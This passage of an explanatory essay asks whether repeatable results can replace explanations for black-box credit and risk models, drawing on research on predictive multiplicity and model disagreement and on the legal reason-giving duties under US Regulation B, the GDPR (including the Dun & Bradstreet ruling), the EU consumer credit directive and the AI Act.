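Comparing the table's decisions with outcomes is enough to show that it is useless, though, even without an explanation. If 80% of applicants would repay, the table makes the right decision half the time, while lending to everyone would be right 80% of the time. Rerunning the decisions would not reveal this.

### The same mistake on every run

Suppose the bank uses the original toy model, with a pass mark of 30, but a programming error makes the model count every missed payment twice. Another applicant has an income of 3,000, a debt ratio of 35% and one missed payment. The correct score is 50 + 30 − 35 − 10 = 35, which is enough for a loan. The faulty program gives 25, so the bank refuses the loan. A repeatability test would record 25 on all 300 runs, so the model would pass the test.

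People can rely on this model in the sense that they can predict what it will do. But someone who relies on a credit decision usually expects it to be right as well. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) make the same point about a related kind of consistency, that a set of models can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

Failing a repeatability test is still evidence against a decision. If the bank's system refuses someone on seven runs out of ten and accepts them on the other three, that person has a good reason not to rely on it. Passing the test removes only that reason for distrust.

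### Equally accurate models that disagree

A repeatable and fairly accurate model can still refuse someone because of an accident during training. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" when several models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. These models all belong to the Rashomon set of near-best models.

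Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. In lending terms, suppose that people with either a credit card or a car loan repaid, while people with neither (no track record) or both (too much debt) defaulted. A weighted sum of the two features can't capture this pattern, so the best it can do is get three of the four groups right. Four models manage that:

| Past borrowers | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
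|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 with neither | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse | lend |
| 25 with a car loan only | repaid | lend | lend | refuse | lend |
| 25 with a credit card only | repaid | lend | refuse | lend | lend |
| 25 with both | defaulted | lend | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each model is right about 75 people, and any two of them disagree about 50. Each is a fixed formula, so it gives the same answer about the same person on every run. Three of the models would give a loan to someone who has only a credit card. If the bank happened to end up with Model 2, it will refuse that person every time, even though Model 2 is no more accurate than the others.

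*Observational Multiplicity* (2025) argues that if the bank was justified in training one such model, it would have been equally justified in training another that scores the same person differently. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation, in which an applicant can point to an equally accurate model that would have approved her.

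The accident of which model a bank trained affects a borrower more when the model is a black box, because she can't find out what it rewards and adapt to it. The bank might reply that every rule is arbitrary at the margin. A speed limit of 50 could just as well have been 52, and that doesn't excuse a driver who was doing 60. This reply is fair for a points card, because a borrower who has seen the card can adapt to it, much as drivers who know the limit in advance can keep to it.

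### How many people this affects

In an early study, Marx and colleagues took eight US datasets, mostly about whether offenders would be arrested again, and looked for linear models whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people got a different prediction from at least one such model. On one set of COMPAS records the figure was 44%, and switching to a single competing model could change the predictions for 17% of people. On COMPAS data about violent offences, competing models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people.

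Those figures count anyone whom *some* near-best model would treat differently, even if a bank or court would be very unlikely to train that model. Cooper and colleagues asked instead how often models from ordinary retraining disagree. They trained 101 random forests on random resamples of the same COMPAS records and calculated, for each person, the chance that two of the forests agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 B₀ B₁ / (B (B − 1))

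B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models predicting each outcome. The value is 1 if all 101 models agree and about 0.5 if they split 50 to 51. For about half of the people it was below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the predictions for them were essentially a coin toss, even though each forest would always have repeated its own prediction.

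Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found a wider range in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For their main experiments they trained 1,000 networks on medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and design. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The diagnosis depended on the choice of network for 1.2% of images in one blood-cell experiment and for 50% in one breast-ultrasound experiment. Statistical tests could distinguish almost none of the networks by accuracy, and a high score on one set of held-out images was a poor guide to the score on another.

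The most reassuring result comes from a study of a risk score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternative points scores from records of past releases and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two scores picked at random agreed on 91% of these people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off.

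This agreement was higher than it had to be. Singh and Castillo calculated that in a large pool of models that are each wrong on a share L of cases, two models agree on average on at least about 1 − 2L(1 − L) of cases. The scores they started from were wrong about 35% of the time, which gives a minimum of about 55%. They suggest that their models agreed more than this partly because each had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's risk for progress in rehabilitation. The points still varied a lot from one score to another, so two models could rate someone high-risk for different reasons.

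The size of the problem depends on the task. Models that make fewer errors can disagree less, and credit models may disagree less than models of reoffending. A bank has to measure the disagreement on its own applicants, which requires training other models rather than rerunning the same one.

Models can agree simply because they share a training set. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) created artificial data in which the outcomes for half of the cases were random. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same sample, the trees agreed even on many of the random cases, because they had all learned the same chance patterns. Just 200 trees trained on random resamples revealed much more disagreement.

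### When the models split

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that organisations keep a small set of alternative models and calculate a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models in the minority. If 40 of the bank's 50 models refuse the applicant and 10 accept her, her conflict ratio is 0.2, out of a maximum of 0.5. The researchers argue that when equally accurate models produce a high conflict ratio for a person, they can't predict that person's outcome reliably, however accurate they are on average. A ratio of zero is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, since the bank may not have trained the models that would disagree.

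A majority vote makes the result more stable, but a vote of 26 to 24 could easily go the other way with another 50 models. Cooper and colleagues' system gives no decision when the models disagree too much. On an income dataset, single random forests were wrong 17% of the time. The system was wrong on 8% of the cases it decided, while the error rate on the cases it set aside was close to 40%. The split cases are therefore mostly hard ones, and a loan officer who receives them may not do much better than the models.

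Singh and Castillo prefer to give people the benefit of the doubt by using each person's lowest risk score. Compared with the ordinary scores, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled risky from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend the policy for punitive decisions, where overestimating risk harms the individual. A bank that lent to anyone whom at least one model rated creditworthy would itself lose money on the extra defaults, and might reasonably want a human to decide instead.

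### What repeatability does provide

Repeatability still has uses that no other test replaces. The most direct is detecting chance in the result. If a model approves a loan on one run and refuses it on the next, given the same file, that single deviation is enough to prove that something other than the applicant's finances decided the outcome.

Repeatability also makes errors easier to investigate. In the example with the double-counted payment, an engineer could run the refused file again without the missed payment and see the score rise from 25 to 45. It should have risen by only 10 points, so the 20-point jump reveals the fault. If the score varied by 15 points between identical runs, she could easily miss the fault.

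Repeatability also helps show what a model update changes. Suppose a bank runs 10,000 old files through its current model and a new version. With a repeatable system, every difference in the decisions comes from the update. If chance alone changes 2% of decisions between runs, about 200 files will differ even without an update, and an update that harms 50 people may go unnoticed.

Repeatability matters most to the applicant when it makes a counterfactual explanation more dependable. If the bank tells her that a debt ratio of 30% would have been enough, this is useful only if the model would accept her file with that ratio, both this month and when she reapplies. Repeatability is therefore better described as a condition for useful explanations than as a replacement for them.

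### Validated accuracy as the stronger substitute

Evidence that a model is usually right is a better candidate for replacing explanations than repeatability. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends relying on such evidence in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for mood disorders without an agreed explanation of why it helps. London argues that medical theories have often been wrong, so careful testing of whether a treatment or a model works is a better guide than a plausible explanation of how it works.

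Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give this a philosophical basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Their view, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a model's result if the process behind it produces correct results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability can come from formal checks and validation, robustness tests, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They don't think a justified belief settles what to do, because a doctor who has good reason to believe a model's result still has to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

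This is a much stronger case than the one for repeatability, and it deals with both the coin-toss table and the double-counted payments, provided that the validation includes enough people with missed payments. But the accuracy figure has to measure the right thing. Singh and Castillo found that the Catalan prison score in current use was 71.5% accurate for people released in 2019. Since 29% of them reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been 71% accurate. The score missed 84% of those who reoffended. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective had a different problem, because its accuracy depended on asthma patients continuing to get intensive care.

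The test cases may also differ from the case at hand. A bank normally learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it validates its model on people it accepted and then applies the result to people it refuses. Lending to a random 1% of rejected applicants helps only a little. With 5,000 rejections a year, that makes 50 loans. If 30 are repaid, the bank can estimate only that between about 46% and 74% of rejected applicants would have repaid.

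London's comparison with aspirin is weaker here too. A patient wants an accurate diagnosis as much as the doctor does, and often finds out whether the treatment worked. A refused borrower never finds out whether the decision was right, and the bank may hardly notice the good customers it turned away.

Above all, a person can't use an average accuracy figure to contest a decision. If the applicant believes that one of her missed payments belongs to somebody else, telling her that the model is right 85% of the time doesn't address her complaint, because she would need to know whether that payment counted. An accuracy figure also can't show that the model relied on acceptable grounds. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every case in the data, and so were equally accurate. Gender influenced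 one of them, and a customer would have good reason to object only to that one, since the other relied on facts such as income and tax history.

### Loan officers can't fully explain themselves either

Some writers think the demand for explanations is unfair because human decision-makers can't meet it. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. We accept a judge's reasons in everyday terms, without asking how her neurons produced them, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should aim for the same level.

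*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a blog post by the law firm Debevoise, applies the idea to lending. A loan officer who rejects an applicant probably can't say how much her general view of the economy influenced her, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's side income would last. She can give the main factors behind her decision, and the post argues that companies can already explain most decisions by generative AI about as well.

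The psychological premise is well supported. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers gave reasons for their choice, but none mentioned the position of the stockings.

The conclusion is harder to accept. In Debevoise's comparison, the AI tool can report the two factors that weighed most in its decision, but it is disputed whether anyone can report those factors truthfully for a black box. The post itself concedes that a language model's own account of its reasons is almost certainly inaccurate. One could also draw the opposite lesson from the stockings and trust loan officers less. Banks give them written criteria partly for that reason.

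The applicant can also ask an officer a follow-up question or show her a document, and the officer may change her mind. An officer's blind spots affect the people she sees, and a colleague may not share them, but a single model's blind spot can affect 200,000 applications a year. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations justify a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people.

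Models are also easier to investigate. A bank can run a model on the same file 300 times, or delete one note and run it again, whereas a loan officer would remember the file and the note. That seems a good reason to expect more evidence about a model's decisions than about an officer's, even if full explanations remain out of reach. Repeatability also can't be the main reason people trust loan officers, since few officers would pass the test.

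### Combining the substitutes

If the bank keeps records and can rerun the model, the applicant may still get some of what she wants without an explanation. PDPC recommends keeping an audit trail of how a model was trained and of the decisions made with it, and a recorder that captures all the input data. Suppose the record shows two missed payments, and she proves that one belongs to another customer. The bank corrects the entry and runs the same version of the model again. In the toy model her score rises from 20 to 30, and she gets the loan. The same procedure works with a black box because it doesn't require an explanation. But she has to know which entry to challenge, and she can't tell from a record of 20 features which ones mattered.

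A fairness test provides evidence that accuracy can't. Two models that make identical predictions for real customers may make different ones when the bank changes the gender in each file and reruns the models. The coin-toss table would still pass this test, and so could a model that infers gender from other features.

Human review can go further, because a reviewer can listen to the applicant, correct the record and overrule the model. But the applicant then gets a new decision, with the reviewer's reasons rather than the model's. If the reviewer mostly follows the score she sees, her decision still depends on which model the bank happened to train. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tests this in college admissions by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees. A bank could do the same with its loan officers and compare their decisions.

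| Substitute | Which facts counted? | What would have changed the result? | Was the bank right to refuse her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | No answer | No answer alone, but makes reruns with changed facts dependable | Rules out chance between runs, but not error or an accident of training |
| Validated accuracy | No answer | No answer | Shows how often such decisions are right, if the test cases resemble hers |
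| Fairness tests | Only whether the tested attribute mattered | Only for that attribute, which she usually can't change | Can reveal one ground for objecting |
| Decision records | Which facts went in, but not how they counted | No answer alone, but lets the bank rerun the right version | Can expose a wrong entry |
| Human review | The reviewer's reasons, not the model's | What the reviewer would accept | Can correct the decision, if the reviewer is free to disagree with the model |

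## What law and supervisors require when a decision cannot be explained

Whether the bank can meet its legal duties to the applicant with a letter about 300 identical refusals depends on whom each rule protects. Rules that protect the applicant tend to require reasons for her own refusal, while those that protect depositors and the financial system can be met with other evidence that the model works.

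### Specific reasons under Regulation B

In the United States, lenders must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

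The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Under the regulation, it isn't enough to say that the lender followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. So the bank can't just write "you scored 20 and needed 30", although this is true.

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant might receive a letter that lists only "debt ratio, missed payments". She would know which factors counted, but not what would have changed the result. The lender must also name a factor it used even if its connection with repayment makes no sense to her, such as the age of her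 car. It can't substitute a more plausible reason.

The commentary gives two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. With the toy model and some invented averages, the two methods give different letters:

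| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +30 | +35 | 5 | +45 | 15 |
| Debt ratio | −40 | −45 | none | −22 | 18 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −10 | 10 | −5 | 15 |

Both letters comply, but they give different main reasons. Under the first method, the main reason is her missed payments, followed by her income. Under the second, it is her debt ratio, which isn't a reason at all under the first method because people who only just pass have even more debt.

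Both methods also assume that the applicant has a separate score for each factor, which a points card provides but boosted trees and neural networks don't. The commentary allows any other method that gives substantially similar results, though it is hard to say what "similar" means for a model that neither method fits. A bank could calculate SHAP shares against people who only just passed. For a points card, this gives exactly the same shortfalls as the first method. For a black box, the shares don't show how factors combine, but the regulation doesn't require that. A letter based on these shares might well comply if the factors it names were the principal ones, which the bank may find difficult to prove.

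A bank must still give reasons for refusing a loan when a loan officer is involved in the decision. If the model refuses the applicant, the reasons have to come from the model. If she passes the model and the officer refuses her, they have to come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, they have to come from both, so a bank that sends only its uncertain cases to people must still explain the model's part in them.

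### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers lenders that use complex algorithms. When the CFPB published the circular, it said that these lenders must give applicants specific reasons, just as other lenders must, and its director said that a black-box model does not release a company from its legal responsibilities.

The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. These included circular 2023-03, which covered the use of sample forms for refusal letters. But the duty itself is in the regulation, and a circular only explains how the agency reads the law. The commentary still requires accurate reasons and has no exception for complex models.

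The agency may since have issued similar guidance. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, an article in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports a circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, with much the same content as the withdrawn one. The two circulars' numbers are so similar that the article may have confused them.

The CFPB did change Regulation B itself in 2026. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of 22 April removed the "effects test" and stated that the ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*,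 an article by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The summary of the rule by CFPB (2026) lists these three subjects but not the duty to give reasons.

The applicant therefore still gets her letter, but it may be less useful to her. Suppose it names her district, and the bank refuses far more people from one ethnic group because many of them live there. She can no longer use Regulation B to challenge that effect alone, though she may still have a case under state law. The law firm Steptoe, in *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, notes that many states keep disparate-impact liability, and mentions a 2025 Massachusetts settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

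### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. There were also clear signs that the information it gave her was wrong, because it showed her to have very good credit standing.

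The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer alone makes about them and that affect them significantly. In 2019, an Austrian court found that a company had breached its duty to give this information to CK, a woman it had scored. Another court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the company should hand over, and appointed an expert. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information.

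The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision.

The Court said the Vienna court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. It also said that simply handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is describing every step of the process in detail. Under the ruling, the complexity of the processing does not release a company from its duty to explain.

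For the bank's neural network, this excludes both the file of 12,301 parameters and the 34-hour list of multiplications. The explanation "A debt ratio of 30% would have been enough" might be acceptable, even if the bank can't interpret its network.

Relying on the counterfactual alone would be risky. The Court wrote that the Vienna court *could* find such a statement sufficient, so another court might not. It also required the explanation to let a person understand which of her data the company used. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, the Court goes slightly further and says that she must also understand how the company used them. One altered file that would have passed reveals little about which data were used or how. A careful bank would probably list the data it used, name what weighed most and then add the counterfactual.

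The judgment treats secrecy and complexity differently. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Disclosure to the authority would not solve the problem of complexity, because its staff could not interpret the network either, and there is no similar procedure for such cases.

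CK's right under the GDPR depends on the decision being solely automated. According to *The Hollow Explanation*, a blog post about these rights (SmarterArticles, 2026), the Court had already held in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The right therefore still applies when a loan officer just approves whatever the score suggests, but it might not when the officer really decides.

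### Two newer European rights

The EU's consumer credit rules largely close this gap. Under Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), it is enough that the assessment of a borrower *involves* automated processing of personal data. The borrower can then ask for human intervention, which the directive defines as three rights:

- to get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision
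- to give the lender her own point of view
- to ask for a review of the assessment and of the decision.

A lender that refuses an applicant must tell her without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell her so, and explain that she has a right to human assessment and how she can contest the decision. Governments have to write the directive into national law, and Article 48 requires them to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026.

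The directive entitles the applicant to both an explanation and a review, so a bank can't offer the review in place of the explanation. A review that corrects a mistake in her file and reverses the refusal might satisfy her in practice. But if a loan officer confirms the refusal, the applicant still has a right to hear how the model assessed her, and if the model is a black box, the officer may be able to offer only an attribution or a counterfactual. The directive also requires the bank to use relevant and accurate information about her finances, so she has another ground to challenge a wrong entry.

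Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also gives people a right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations", as SmarterArticles quotes it, of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

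A bank could describe the system's role without explaining how the model works, for instance by saying that the model gave the applicant a score of 20 and that staff had set the cut-off at 30. That would hardly cover the main elements of the decision, because it leaves out why the applicant scored 20. The EU's 2026 Omnibus amendments changed the timetable for high-risk systems, so banks need to check the amended AI Act for when these duties start. The GDPR already covers the applicant if the decision was solely automated.

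### Waivers and capital floors

Financial supervisors, by contrast, care mainly about whether a bank understands its models well enough to manage their risks. Their guidelines on model risk management cover how a firm approves, documents, tests and monitors its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed such guidelines for a September 2025 paper and found that few mention explainability, although many of the provisions assume it. For example, someone independent of the developers must judge whether a model is conceptually sound, and senior managers must understand it well enough to challenge it.

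The paper concludes that a strict requirement to explain how a model reaches its results may be hard to meet with complex models. The guidelines can even require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because complexity raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating means more frequent and intensive checks. Supervisors differ on models that a firm buys from outside. US guidance lets banks rely more on benchmarking and on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a model the firm doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose.

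In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) revised E-23, its guideline on this subject. Under the November 2023 draft, independent validators should make sure that a model is understandable to the relevant stakeholders, though the final wording may differ. A record that the model repeats its results would not be enough to meet this expectation, but the expectation doesn't by itself give a refused applicant a right to reasons.

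Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose some flexibility. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. A supervisor could then waive part of the explainability standard if the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better" and falls only a little short of the standard. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as:

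- frequent stability and repeatability tests, including some by third parties
- continuous monitoring of the outputs
- stricter data management and human oversight
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme situations.

Some credit models might not qualify. On the credit data that Elhadri and colleagues used, the best black box's lead was small enough to be noise, so a bank with similar results would struggle to call its network unambiguously better.

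The paper cites Singapore's framework for the repeatability tests, but says they should show whether outputs stay consistent "under varying conditions". Singapore defines repeatability as consistency in the *same* scenario. A test that varies the economy or the mix of borrowers is closer to a robustness test, and more useful to a supervisor.

For models that calculate a bank's capital, the money it must have available to absorb losses, the paper suggests a compromise. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or apply a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement below the result of a standard method. Suppose the standard method requires 100 million and the bank's model only 60 million. With a floor of 70%, the bank would need 70 million, and with a stricter floor of 85% for black boxes, it would need 85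 million.

The floor is a sensible measure for supervisors because it limits the damage when nobody can tell whether the model is too optimistic, but it does nothing for refused applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that existing model guidelines don't explicitly cover what a firm owes the customers its models affect, and they think the guidelines should. Their proposals are their own views, so a bank can't use the paper to claim a waiver.

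### Insurance supervisors

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a paper on AI in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. The association wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations of an AI system's outcomes, particularly where those outcomes matter to consumers or to an insurer's solvency, or where the law requires explanations.

The paper gives insurers several ways to deal with a model they can't explain. They can use only simple models, or keep complex ones in the background to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. They can also allow complex models only with explanation tools such as SHAP or LIME. Where the risk is high or the tools are too limited, insurers could consider a simpler model. If they still can't reach the desired level of explainability, they should adopt and document complementary measures, such as enhanced data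 management and human oversight.

If the bank in the running example were an insurer that had raised the applicant's premium, the order of these options would matter to her, because a simpler model would give her reasons, while complementary measures might only make a wrong premium less likely. The association also recommends giving auditors and supervisors more technical detail than policyholders, which is reasonable as long as the policyholder's shorter version still describes the same model.

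### Whether attributions satisfy the law

Banks that can't interpret their models often rely on attributions, but several researchers doubt that these meet the legal standard. The blog SmarterArticles describes three papers from 2026, though its summaries are weak evidence for the details. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reportedly finds that most research meant to connect the law with explanation tools fails to do so. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany are said to show that, for mathematical reasons, people can't use the most popular methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong.

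The last finding is only partly relevant, because even a perfect explanation doesn't justify a decision. The Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation with the ability to contest a decision, and a person can contest one even if the explanation doesn't prove an error. For example, someone who learns that her missed payments counted heavily knows which entry to check.

A stronger objection follows from the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that an attribution may not show how the model responds to a change. This may not matter much under Regulation B, since the lender has to name the factor but not explain how it affected the decision. It matters more in the EU, where the explanation has to cover the procedure and principles actually applied, and a correct SHAP share can give the applicant a false idea of them.

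Attributions therefore seem more likely to satisfy American law than European law, though this is an inference from the wording of the rules, and courts may decide otherwise. A bank can strengthen its position by rerunning the model with the changes suggested in its letter.

### Where repeatability would be accepted

The letter about 300 identical refusals fails under Regulation B because it names no factor. It fails under the GDPR because it doesn't tell the applicant which data the bank used or how, and knowing that a calculation always gives the same result doesn't make it intelligible. The consumer credit directive requires an explanation that covers the logic of the processing, which the letter doesn't mention.

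| Rule or proposal | Does it require reasons for her refusal? | What repeatability is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes, the principal factors | Checking that the stated factors still hold on a rerun |
| GDPR | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Making a counterfactual dependable |
| Consumer credit directive | Yes, if she asks | Letting a reviewer rerun a corrected file |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, the main elements of the decision | Supporting the explanation |
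| Waivers proposed by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | No, they concern the supervisor | One of several safeguards |
| Insurance supervisors' paper | Meaningful explanations where outcomes matter to consumers | Possibly one of the complementary measures |
| Singapore's framework | No, it is voluntary | A fallback when nobody can explain the model |

Even in Singapore, the repeatability fallback doesn't cover everything a customer might expect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite principles from the country's financial regulator under which firms should give people a way to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. A bank that answered every inquiry with its repeatability record would tell customers little about the decisions they asked about.

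The Austrian case suggests a better use for such records, which is to test an explanation. The expert wanted a year of scores produced by the same rule so that CK could check what the company had told her. Those scores might also have exposed the conflict between her good score on paper and the bad one that lost her the contract, a difference the Court said the company had to explain.

The bank could also use its 300 runs to check a counterfactual before putting it in the applicant's letter. The letter should tell her which of her data the model used and how long the bank expects to keep using that version.
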